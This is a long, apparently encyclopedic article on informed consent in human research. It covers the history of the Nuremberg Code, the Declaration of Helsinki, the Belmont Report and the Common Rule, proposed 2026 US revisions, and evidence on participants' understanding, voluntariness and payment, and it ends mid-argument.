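# Informed consent in research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki, the Belmont Report and the Common Rule

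## Where the consent rules came from

Informed consent in research is a competent person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study, based on adequate information and understanding. In most countries researchers must normally get it before they test a drug on someone or draw blood for an experiment. The requirement took its modern form between 1947 and 1991, largely through four documents: the Nuremberg Code, written by American judges at a war crimes trial; the Declaration of Helsinki, written by physicians; the Belmont Report, written by a US national commission; and the Common Rule, a US federal regulation.

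Patients consent to ordinary medical treatment too, but they have more reason to insist on being asked about research. *The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, 1979) distinguishes the two by purpose. Medical practice aims solely at the good of a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research aims to test a hypothesis and so contribute to general knowledge. A surgeon who tries something new on one patient is not doing research just because the procedure is new, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. When a study tests a therapy, treatment and research happen together, and the commission's rule was that an activity with any element of research must be reviewed.

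The difference matters because patients normally trust their doctors to choose what is best for them. In *Fifty Years Later*, a history of the Nuremberg Code, Shuster (1997) argued that this trust may be misplaced in research, where the physician's main goal is to test a hypothesis by following a protocol. Participants may also be taking risks for the benefit of strangers, and nobody else is in a good position to make that choice for them.

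Valid consent has four elements. Disclosure is what the researcher tells the prospective participant. Comprehension is what that person understands of it. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion (a threat of harm) and undue influence (an excessive or improper offer or other overture). Competence is the ability to make the decision oneself and, in law, the standing to do so. The Belmont Report lists only three elements, calling disclosure "information" and covering competence under comprehension.

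Point 1 of *The Nuremberg Code* already required competence, voluntariness, comprehension and disclosure, thirty-two years before the Belmont Report. The judges wrote that the person must have "legal capacity to give consent" (competence), be able to exercise "free power of choice" without force, fraud, deceit or duress (voluntariness), and have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to reach an enlightened decision (comprehension). Before accepting consent, the experimenter must disclose the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, the hazards reasonably to be expected, and the possible effects on health.

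### The Nuremberg Code

The Nuremberg Code came out of the Doctors' Trial, the first of twelve trials that the United States held at Nuremberg after the international trial of Germany's major war criminals. Twenty-three defendants, all but three of them physicians, faced charges of murder and torture in medical experiments on concentration camp inmates. The trial ran from December 1946 to July 1947. The court acquitted seven defendants and convicted sixteen, seven of whom it sentenced to death.

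According to Shuster, the defence lawyers caught the prosecution off guard by arguing that "civilized" nations, among them France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, had also performed dangerous experiments on prisoners, often without consent. They pointed to American malaria research, which had used more than 800 prisoners. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and medical historian testifying for the prosecution, answered that the American research was wrong too, because prisoners were in a forced situation and could not be volunteers.

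The prosecution therefore had to explain when a risky experiment is permissible. It called Andrew Ivy, a well-known American physiologist, who testified that prisoners in democratic countries could refuse without fear of punishment and that the malaria experiments were therefore justified. Under cross-examination he conceded that nobody in the United States or abroad had written down principles for such research before December 1946, and that the American Medical Association had drawn up its own specifically for the trial. He was wrong about other countries, since the German interior ministry had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent. The defence argument could not excuse killing inmates who had never consented, but it showed how little American researchers had put in writing.

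Historians still dispute who wrote the Code. Telford Taylor, the chief prosecutor, credited one of the judges, Harold Sebring. Others have credited Ivy, or Leo Alexander, a neuropsychiatrist who advised the prosecution. Shuster concluded from the transcript and background documents that the authorship was shared, and the wording supports this. In an April 1947 memorandum to Taylor, Alexander called "legally valid voluntary consent" essential and required sufficient disclosure, sufficient understanding and the absence of duress. Ivy's principles for the American Medical Association contain phrases about the good of society and animal experiments that reappear almost unchanged in points 2 and 3 of the Code. The judges made the consent requirement more emphatic and added the participant's right to stop.

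The judges wrote "absolutely essential" where Alexander had written "essential", and they made no exception for parents, guardians, emergencies or harmless studies. Read literally, point 1 forbids research on infants, unconscious patients and people with advanced dementia, since none of them has the legal capacity to consent. The judges also gave everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment a personal duty to check the quality of consent, which they may not delegate with impunity. This wording suits a trial of doctors who had experimented on captives against their will, but it is poorly suited to a children's hospital. The later documents all provide for people who cannot consent.

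Most of the other nine points limit what a researcher may do even to a willing participant. The experiment must be expected to produce results useful to society that no other method could supply, and it must build on animal experiments and knowledge of the disease. Qualified scientists must conduct it, prepare properly and avoid unnecessary suffering. The risk may never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Point 5 bars experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps", where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects, an exception that seems inconsistent with the other points.

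Point 10 of the Nuremberg Code requires the scientist in charge to be ready to end the experiment if it seems likely to injure, disable or kill. Point 9 lets the participant end it too, but only on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. Later rules are broader and let participants withdraw at any time. Ivy had told the court that participants might not always have a right to withdraw, because the prisoners in the malaria studies could not simply leave the experiment once they were infected.

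The Code's legal standing was weak from the start. Fifty years on, Shuster noted that no nation had adopted all of it as law and no major medical association had adopted it as its code of ethics. But its central requirement, that people consent to being experimented on, also appears in Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Many American doctors thought the Code had little to do with them. Jay Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, later described their attitude as the belief that it was a good code for barbarians but unnecessary for ordinary physicians.

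### The Declaration of Helsinki

Physicians preferred to write their own rules, and in 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki. Because doctors often treat and study the same patient, the Declaration distinguished therapeutic research, which might help the patient who took part, from non-therapeutic research, which served only science. It called the first kind "clinical research combined with professional care".

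For non-therapeutic research, the Declaration of Helsinki stayed close to the Nuremberg Code and required free consent from a fully informed person. For therapeutic research, it asked the doctor to obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". A doctor who judged that the truth would distress a patient could therefore withhold it. If the Belmont Report's distinction between research and practice is right, the stricter rule should have applied to therapeutic research, because a sick person being treated by the researcher is the one most likely to mistake a study for care.

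The Declaration of Helsinki also allowed a guardian to consent for a legally incompetent person. This made possible research on childhood diseases and dementia that point 1 of the Nuremberg Code had, on its face, prohibited.

Shuster reported that some critics accused the World Medical Association of purposely trying to undermine the Nuremberg Code to distance doctors from Nazi medical crimes. The accusation became easier to believe in 1992, when the association elected Hans-Joachim Sewering, a former member of the SS, as its president. He withdrew after public criticism. But his election is poor evidence of what the drafters intended in 1964, and they did need some rule for children and incapacitated patients.

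The 1975 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki narrowed doctors' discretion. Researchers now had to submit their protocols to an independent committee, and a doctor who thought it essential not to obtain consent had to give the committee specific reasons. The World Medical Association also advised that a doctor outside the study should ask for consent if the patient depended on the investigator. In 2000, the association dropped the formal division between therapeutic and non-therapeutic research.

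In its 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association replaced "subjects" with "participants" and addressed the principles to everyone involved in medical research, where earlier versions had chiefly addressed physicians. Researchers must give information in plain language and may document consent electronically. A representative who decides for someone else must consider the preferences and values that person has expressed. Long-term storage of data and samples should follow the association's separate declaration on health databases and biobanks. Researchers must disclose any incentives they offer, but the association gave no test for when a payment is too large. It also required researchers to ensure that participants understand the information, without specifying how.

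### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

Neither the Nuremberg Code nor the Declaration of Helsinki stopped a study that American government doctors were already running. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to observe untreated syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It enrolled 399 men with syphilis and 201 without it, who served as a comparison group. The doctors told the men that they were treating them for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, but they were watching the disease take its course. According to the activists butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, the doctors at first planned to continue for six months. The study went on for forty years.

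Penicillin, which cures syphilis, became widely available in the 1940s. The doctors running the Tuskegee study withheld it because they were studying how the disease progressed without treatment. The study was about fifteen years old when the judges at Nuremberg wrote point 1 of the Nuremberg Code. It ended in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee, passed documents to the Associated Press. The outcry led Congress to pass the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974 and created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report.

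Congress asked the commission to identify the basic ethical principles behind research on people. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers and ethicists. They drew on a four-day discussion at the Belmont Conference Center in February 1976 and monthly meetings over nearly four years. They chose principles over a longer list of rules because, they wrote, rules often fail to cover complex situations and sometimes conflict.

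The Belmont Report sets out three ethical principles for research with human subjects. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those whose ability to do so is diminished. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The report matches each principle to a practice: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of participants.

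Consent, in the commission's words, "is derived primarily from the principle of respect for persons", so consent alone cannot make a study ethical. If the doctors at Tuskegee had told the men everything and some had still agreed, the doctors would have respected those men's choices but still let them sicken and die of a curable disease, which beneficence forbids. They would also have placed the burden of the research on disadvantaged rural Black men, although, as the commission pointed out, syphilis was by no means confined to them. The commission also limited what consent can justify by stating that brutal or inhumane treatment of participants is never morally justified.

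A researcher who deceives participants about a study can wrong them even if the study is safe and useful and they were chosen fairly. A review committee that considers only risk will miss this.

### The Common Rule

The Belmont Report states principles, and the commission deliberately made no specific recommendations for administrative action in it. Enforceable duties came from regulation. The Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal, traces them to rules that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare first published in 1974. Its successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), revised the rules in the early 1980s. Fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a common version in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule. It is subpart A of part 46 in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Separate HHS subparts add protections for pregnant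 women, fetuses and newborns, for prisoners, and for children.

The Common Rule applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or support. A company that pays for its own study and needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not have to follow the rule unless a state law or its own policy requires it to. Trials of drugs and medical devices come under the FDA's own regulations, which are similar but not identical, so a federally funded drug trial may have to satisfy both. In September 2022 the FDA proposed changes to bring the two closer, but it had not finalized them as of April 2026, according to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

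The Common Rule covers research on stored samples and records only if the researcher can readily ascertain the identity of the person they came from. If the name and other identifiers have been removed from a blood sample, the rule doesn't apply to research on it, and researchers don't need the donor's consent.

Institutional review boards (IRBs) enforce the rules day to day. An IRB is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve a study before it starts. Outside the United States, it is usually called a research ethics committee. An IRB includes at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. Its members check that the researchers have reduced the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, that participants are selected fairly, and that the researchers will obtain and document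 consent. The board can demand changes, refuse approval or halt a study under way. It may also waive consent for some studies of minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.

Federal funding backs the boards' authority. An institution that wants HHS funds for research on people must file a written commitment to follow the rules, called a Federalwide Assurance, with the department's Office for Human Research Protections. If the office suspends the assurance, the institution can no longer conduct the research that depends on it. In 2026 HHS announced that it was updating the assurance to reduce burden and to clarify when the regulations apply.

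The Common Rule stayed almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017, which most researchers had to follow from January 2019. The revision introduced broad consent, which lets people agree in advance to future research on their stored data or samples. The revisers also tried to reduce review boards' work on safer studies. Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist whom Kusterbeck interviewed, described wider exemptions and fewer repeat reviews. For instance, boards no longer had to review a study every year once only data analysis remained.

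### The 2026 plan

In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS wrote that it is considering further revisions to the Common Rule to reduce burden and ambiguity while upholding protections. Its examples were clearer terminology, more exemptions for certain low-risk research and easier handling of trivial changes to a protocol. The federal regulatory agenda (RIN 0937-AA16) lists "undue influence" among the terms HHS might clarify.

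The entry also gives the department's reasons. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a political newsletter, quoted its claim that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". HHS argues that participants' safety and scientific progress could both suffer unless attention shifts towards high-risk studies. It also wants rules better suited to hospitals that combine research with everyday care, according to Blizovsky (2026), in *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan. He added that HHS concedes that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the new rules differently.

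Dissatisfaction with the rule extends beyond those who want less regulation. Molly Klote, a physician and retired army colonel, became director of the Office for Human Research Protections in early 2025 and arranged for a new staff member to study provisions of the revised rule. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that the government dismissed her that July, after six months in the post.

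Gill objects that the plan serves researchers, and the private industry behind them, at the expense of vulnerable participants. Butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid fear for immigration detainees, prisoners, Medicaid patients, nursing home residents and children. The evidence doesn't support all of these concerns. The plan concerns subpart A, and the separate protections for prisoners and children are in other subparts that HHS has not announced it will repeal. But detainees and nursing home residents have no subpart of their own, so a weaker definition of undue influence in subpart A could matter a good deal for them.

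Blizovsky raises the more practical difficulty that researchers already have exemptions, expedited review and waivers, so HHS needs to explain what these lack. It also needs to settle who will decide whether a study is exempt, because a researcher in a hurry has a reason to say that it is.

None of this can be settled without the full wording of the new exemptions. *Science* reported on the plan, and on fears that it would weaken protections, on 29 September 2026. Blizovsky found no full wording at the start of October, and the activists writing on 28 October were still objecting to an announcement. For now, the 2017 version of the Common Rule remains in force.

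The four documents differ most in their legal force and in the exceptions they allow to a person's own consent:

| Document | Author | Legal force | Consent by others, or waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code (1947) | American judges, drawing on Alexander and Ivy | Part of a court's judgment; no nation had adopted it whole by 1997 | Neither |
| Declaration of Helsinki (1964, latest revision 2024) | World Medical Association | Professional ethics, not law in itself | Guardians or other representatives may consent; a committee may approve some research without consent |
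| Belmont Report (1979) | US national commission | Statement of principles; a foundation of the Common Rule | Third parties may give permission; researchers may withhold some information under strict conditions |
| Common Rule (1991, revised 2017) | HHS and other federal agencies | Binding regulation for research that these agencies conduct or support | Parents or legal representatives may consent; an IRB may waive consent for some minimal-risk studies |

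## Disclosure and comprehension

Most codes of research ethics list what a researcher should tell people before asking for their consent, such as the procedures, the risks and the right to withdraw. But a list does not settle how much detail to give, or whether to disclose a fact that is not on it. The Belmont Report therefore considers three possible general standards for disclosure.

### Three standards of disclosure

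Under the professional standard, researchers tell people what practitioners in the same field or locality usually tell them. The Belmont Report calls this standard inadequate because "research takes place precisely when a common understanding does not exist". For example, doctors have no customary way of describing the risks of a drug that none of them has yet prescribed.

The reasonable-person standard, which came from malpractice law, requires a doctor to reveal what reasonable people would want to know before deciding about their care. The commission found this insufficient too, because research participants are essentially volunteers and may want to know considerably more about risks they have no need to take than patients do about treatment they need.

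The Belmont Report tentatively proposes a standard of "the reasonable volunteer". Under this standard, researchers should give people enough information to decide whether they want to help advance knowledge, knowing that the procedure is not necessary for their care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it.

Suppose a company is testing a new drug to prevent migraines. A computer assigns half the participants to the drug and half to a placebo, an inactive capsule that looks the same. Neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking which. For twelve weeks, participants must stop taking their usual preventive medicine, and the doctors cannot adjust the dose. They also have a brain scan that the researchers need but that does not affect the participants' treatment.

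A neurologist prescribing a migraine drug usually explains what it is for, how to take it and what the common side effects are. Neurologists don't customarily tell patients that a computer will choose their treatment, because that doesn't happen in ordinary practice. A researcher who followed the professional standard could therefore leave the random assignment and the placebo out of the disclosure.

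A reasonable patient would want to know about both. She would also want to know that her migraines may get worse without her usual medicine, and that she can get approved drugs without joining the study. To satisfy a reasonable volunteer, the researcher would add that the scan will not benefit her, that the drug may have harms nobody has seen yet, and that her doctor cannot raise the dose if it isn't working.

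### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule requires researchers to provide the information that a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to participate (45 CFR 46.116, 2019). The Belmont Report had criticised a version of this test that concerned decisions about care. The Common Rule's test concerns the decision to join a study, and someone making that decision would want to know about the brain scan. The test therefore comes close to the reasonable-volunteer standard, despite its name.

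The section also lists basic elements that researchers must normally disclose:

- that the study is research, what its purposes and procedures are, how long participation lasts and which procedures are experimental
- reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts
- benefits that the participant or others may reasonably expect
- alternative treatments that might be better for the participant
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential
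- for research above minimal risk, whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury
- that participation is voluntary, and that refusing or leaving carries no penalty or loss of benefits
- if the researchers collect identifiable information or samples, whether they might remove the identifiers and reuse the material without asking again

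Where appropriate, researchers must disclose further facts, such as extra costs to the participant or plans to sequence the participant's whole genome. A consent form may not make participants give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence.

Long lists of required disclosures lead to long consent forms, and the 2017 revision tried to correct this. Consent must now begin with a concise presentation of the key information most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to join. The form as a whole must do more than provide "lists of isolated facts". For the migraine trial, the opening might explain that this is research and optional, that half the participants will get a placebo, that everyone must stop their usual medicine for twelve weeks, and that approved drugs are available elsewhere. The scan and the main known side effects probably belong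 there too, but the privacy arrangements can come later in the form.

The regulation does not set a maximum length or specify which facts count as key. The FDA's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024) offers recommendations, but it was still a non-binding draft in February 2026.

### Withholding part of the truth

Some experiments fail if participants know what is being studied. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in groups to compare the lengths of lines. All but one member of each group worked for Asch and deliberately gave wrong answers. He wanted to see whether the real participant would go along with them, and he could hardly have found out if he had first explained that the others were acting.

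The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary to the goals of the research, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan to debrief participants, when appropriate, and to share the results with them.

An experiment like Solomon Asch's conformity studies can meet all three of the Belmont Report's conditions for incomplete disclosure. Telling participants the true purpose beforehand would invalidate the experiment, which the commission distinguished from inconveniencing the investigator. Participants may feel foolish for a few minutes, but they run that risk in everyday life. Afterwards, the researcher can explain that the others in the group were told to give wrong answers, and why. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s are harder to defend. Milgram led participants to believe that they were giving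 a stranger painful electric shocks, and many became severely distressed. He had not warned them of that risk, which was more than minimal.

The commission also ruled out withholding information about risks to win people's cooperation, and it required truthful answers to direct questions. If some of the people in a study are actors and a participant asks about it, the researcher has to say so and lose the data. In many cases, the commission thought, it is enough to tell people beforehand that the researchers will not reveal some features of the study until it is over; people who join on those terms have at least agreed that some information will be withheld.

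Under the Common Rule, an IRB can approve a consent process that omits basic elements, including the purpose of the study. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, it must be impractical to carry out without the omission, and the omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, participants must get the missing information afterwards.

But the board may not alter the section's general requirements, which include the reasonable-person test. If a reasonable person would want to know the hidden purpose before deciding, the board would have to waive the consent requirement altogether, which it can do under the same conditions. This result is odd because the participants did agree to take part in the experiment.

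### What participants understand

People may understand a study poorly even after full disclosure. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies covering 135 groups of trial participants or their guardians. About three-quarters (75.8%) understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 53.3% understood what a placebo was and 52.1% understood randomisation, the assignment of treatments by chance. About a quarter did not understand that they were taking part in research.

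The estimates for placebo and randomisation are imprecise. The plausible range for placebo is 38% to 68%, compared with 71% to 80% for the right to withdraw, partly because only 15 groups had answered questions about placebo. Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement over thirty years, but acknowledged that their analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect one.

How researchers ask the questions also affects the results. Participants did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words, so multiple-choice tests may overstate their understanding. But people interviewed long after giving consent were less able to name a risk, and some may have understood it once but forgotten it. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found good evidence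 of quality for only three of the instruments in use, which did not include the most popular questionnaire.

*PLOS ONE* retracted the 2024 meta-analysis that updated Tam and colleagues' work (*Retraction*, 2025), so the exact percentages are uncertain. But only a very large measurement error could turn 52% into a figure that would reassure anyone running a randomised trial.

### Therapeutic misconception

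A participant in a headache study may know that she has joined a study and still think that her doctor chose her capsule because it was best for her. This is the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that researchers choose a study's procedures for the participant's own medical benefit. It matters for consent because someone who holds it will overlook the risk that the protocol will prevent her doctor from doing what is best for her.

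To examine how common the therapeutic misconception is, Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso (2004), in *Therapeutic misconception in clinical research*, interviewed 225 volunteers from 44 studies at two American medical centres, on conditions including depression, cancer and heart disease. Most interviews took place on the day the person gave consent (Grisso, 2002, *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception*), so forgetting is unlikely to explain many of their mistakes. Participants described their study for 30 to 45 minutes, and scorers searched the whole interview for two mistaken beliefs. One was that the researchers would tailor treatment to the participant in ways the design did not allow. The other was that the participant would benefit in a way that was medically impossible or inconsistent with the design.

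The scorers found the mistaken belief about tailoring in 31% of participants and the unreasonable expectation of benefit in 51%. According to *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (2006), 62% held one or both. Less educated participants were more likely to have the misconception, but participants averaged more than fourteen years of schooling, so poor education can't be the whole explanation. Tam and colleagues reported that 62.4% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, but they measured something different, namely whether participants knew that success was uncertain.

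The bioethicist Scott Kim doubts that such interviews show misunderstanding. In *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*, he argued that seriously ill people join trials hoping to benefit and talk about that hope because it is on their minds, but "this doesn’t mean they do not know what they’re getting into." His argument is a good reason to be wary of the 51% figure, since a hopeful patient may say the drug will help her without having misread the odds. It does less to explain the 31%, because hoping to benefit gives patients no reason to think a doctor can change a fixed dose.

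### Better forms and longer conversations

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all from randomised trials. In the pooled analysis of comparable results, simplified or redesigned forms raised comprehension scores by 1.73 standard deviations, a very large effect, and extended discussions raised them by 0.53. Videos and computer presentations produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

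The result for forms seems to overstate their benefit. Only nine of the 22 redesigned forms significantly improved comprehension, and eight of those nine were tested on people imagining a study. In the ninth trial, researchers asked new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in. None of the simplified forms significantly improved comprehension among people deciding about a real study. Conversation has a better record with such people. In one trial of 230 cancer patients, those who received a telephone call from an oncology nurse scored 83% on comprehension, against 66% for those who did not.

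More recent work has separated the effect of plain wording from that of length. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared the consent form from a real stroke-prevention trial with two simpler versions that used tables and timelines. The researchers based the shorter one on the FDA's draft template for a summary. They randomly gave one of the three forms to each of 334 American adults, who imagined they were considering the trial and answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

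| | Original form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Answered correctly on randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |

The medium and short forms were about equally easy to read, so easy wording alone cannot explain why the medium form did better. The short form probably left out too much, and overall it did no better than the original. This suggests that a key-information summary works as an introduction to the full form, not a replacement for it. More than nine in ten people in every group felt well informed, so asking participants whether they feel informed is a poor way to check whether they are.

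Emanuel and colleagues tested healthy people who had no real decision to make and no one they could ask questions. Given how simplified forms have performed in real studies, the gain would probably be smaller in a clinic.

Miller, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *What is the impact on recruitment*, did study real decisions. They sent either a one-page or a four-page leaflet to 4,201 British patients with inflammatory bowel disease who were eligible for a trial. Of those sent the short leaflet, 17.8% joined, compared with 15.9% of those sent the long one, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not test comprehension, so the result shows only that researchers can probably shorten a leaflet without losing recruits. They did not tell the patients about the comparison, and an ethics committee approved this.

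Some researchers may worry that people who understand a trial better will refuse to join it. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* reports a randomised experiment with hypothetical trials, in which 74 people received an explanation of the scientific reasons for a trial's procedures and 80 did not. The explanation lowered scores for therapeutic misconception from 30.9 to 24.9. Willingness to take part was 52% with the explanation and 56% without it. The difference was not significant, but an experiment this small could have missed a moderate drop.

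### Does valid consent require understanding?

These findings support the argument that much research that review boards have approved lacks valid consent, because valid consent requires understanding and many participants lack that understanding.

The evidence for the second premise is strong, but how many participants' consent is invalid depends on what they must understand. If they must understand everything a researcher discloses, probably half or more of the participants in randomised trials have not validly consented. If they need only know that they are in a study and may leave it, about a quarter still have not.

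Most of the dispute is about the first premise. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued that "informed consent" has two senses. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free from control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. The second is institutionally effective consent, in which a person agrees in the way the rules require. A migraine patient who signs a proper form while believing that her doctor chose her capsule has given effective consent without autonomously authorising the study. The conclusion is therefore true of autonomous authorisation but often false of effective consent.

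This clears up an ambiguity but does not settle whether the researcher may give her the capsule. Faden and Beauchamp thought institutions should design their rules to produce autonomous authorisation as far as possible, and by that standard, rules that leave half of participants confused about randomisation are bad.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, rejected the premise that valid consent requires comprehension. He argued that this requirement mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, makes investigators wholly responsible for what participants understand, and would, if enforced, end many otherwise ethical studies. In his view, researchers must disclose the information properly and should hope that participants understand it, but can sometimes enrol those who don't.

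The burden of enforcement is weak evidence against the premise, since researchers could respond by explaining their studies better. A board's approval also does not protect everyone equally. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips, when a routine treatment without that risk may be available. The board weighed the risks for a typical participant and did not know that she played the violin, so only her own comprehension could have protected her.

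Millum and Bromwich take a position between these two. They argue that the duty to disclose and the need to understand have different grounds, so participants need not understand everything researchers must tell them. This leaves open what participants do need to understand.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent is a waiver. People normally have a claim not to be cut, drugged or deceived, and by consenting they waive that claim for a particular purpose. They need to understand enough to know what they are waiving. A patient in a migraine trial must know that she is agreeing to swallow an unproven drug or a placebo, but she can ignore the consent form's paragraph on data storage.

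This makes the first premise much less demanding. But people can describe the same act in several ways. She knew what she was waiving if she agreed to "take the study capsules", but she may not have known if she agreed to "let a computer decide whether I get any treatment". Manson and O'Neill need a further principle for deciding which description counts, because the validity of consent from someone with a therapeutic misconception depends entirely on that choice.

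In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer shifted the focus from the participant's state of mind to the dealings between researcher and participant. They argued that a researcher may proceed if he has treated the participant fairly and responded reasonably to her expression of consent. He cannot directly observe what she understands, and it would be strange if a misunderstanding he could not detect made his conduct wrong.

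One can reply that this excuses the researcher without showing that the participant consented. If he reasonably but wrongly believes that she agreed to random assignment, he may be blameless, but he has still done something to her that she never agreed to. The belief is also harder to call reasonable now that comprehension studies have found that about half of trial participants misunderstand randomisation. A researcher who knows this has no good reason to assume that the next participant understands it. He could ask her to explain in her own words how her capsule will be chosen.

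## Voluntariness, competence and consent by proxy

Consent is not voluntary if a person agrees to a study only because she is afraid to refuse, even if she understands the study well. The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt and intentional threat of harm, and undue influence as an offer or other overture that is "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper". A prison governor who threatens to stop a prisoner's family visits unless he joins a study is coercing him, while one who offers to release him a year early for joining is unduly influencing him.

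Researchers may try to persuade people to take part in a study. For example, a researcher may tell a man that the study could lead to a hepatitis vaccine and that she hopes he will join. The Belmont Report treats influence as a matter of degree and says that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

Illness and poverty also put pressure on people, but neither is coercion under this definition, because nobody is making a threat. A woman whose cancer has stopped responding to treatment may feel she has to join a trial. If that feeling invalidated her consent, nobody could consent to treatment for a fatal disease either. Hardship matters more for undue influence, because the commission warned that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable.

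The commission counted threatening to withdraw health services to which someone is entitled as undue influence, although this seems to fit its definition of coercion better because it is a threat of harm. The label makes little difference, since coercion and undue influence both invalidate consent. But the example suggests that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends partly on what the person is already entitled to.

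### Prisoners and patients

Suppose researchers offer prisoners a full medical examination and a bed in a quieter unit if they join a drug study. According to Brown University, the commission found that prisoners often volunteered for research to get a competent medical examination. If the prison owes its inmates decent health care, it is making them earn care they are already entitled to. The prison doesn't owe them a quieter bed, so whether that offer is an undue inducement depends on how bad the ordinary cells are.

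The Belmont Report treats research on prisoners as a dilemma within respect for persons. Respect seems to require letting prisoners volunteer, as other adults may. But prison conditions may subtly coerce or unduly influence them into research they would otherwise refuse, in which case respect requires protecting them. The report does not resolve the dilemma, but says that most hard cases involve "balancing competing claims urged by the principle of respect itself".

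When HHS issued its rules on prisoners in 1978, it noted that most testimony to the commission had opposed medical research on prisoners that was not intended to benefit them. HHS now allows non-exempt research with prisoners only in a few categories, such as low-risk studies of imprisonment, research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and research likely to improve the participants' health. The review board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. The board must also find that the advantages of joining, compared with ordinary prison life, are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners so in advance.

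The risks must also be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept. This is probably the most useful condition, because a board can check it without guessing at a prisoner's state of mind. In the example, the researchers could remove much of the pressure by examining every prisoner, whether or not he joins the study. The study would still have to fit one of the permitted categories, and a test of an ordinary new drug on healthy prisoners would not.

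A patient can feel pressure from a doctor who never threatens her or offers her anything. If she has seen the same specialist for ten years, she may worry about losing his goodwill if she refuses to join his trial. He can tell her that she is free to refuse, but he can't be sure she believes him. In such cases, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires that someone independent ask for her consent and that her refusal never affect her care. Having someone else ask makes it easier for her to refuse, although her doctor will usually find out what she decided.

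### Does high pay invalidate consent?

About 60% of 7,648 American studies paid participants, according to a 2025 HHS analysis reported by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The largest fees tend to go to healthy volunteers in Phase 1 trials, which test a drug's safety. Fisher, McManus and colleagues (2021), in *Phase I trial compensation*, had such volunteers report on their trials over three years and found a median payment of $3,070 per trial, a large sum for someone with little money.

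The argument that such fees invalidate consent has three premises:

1. High pay attracts people who would otherwise refuse.
2. It makes them discount the risks.
3. A choice made by discounting the risks is defective, and so is the consent.

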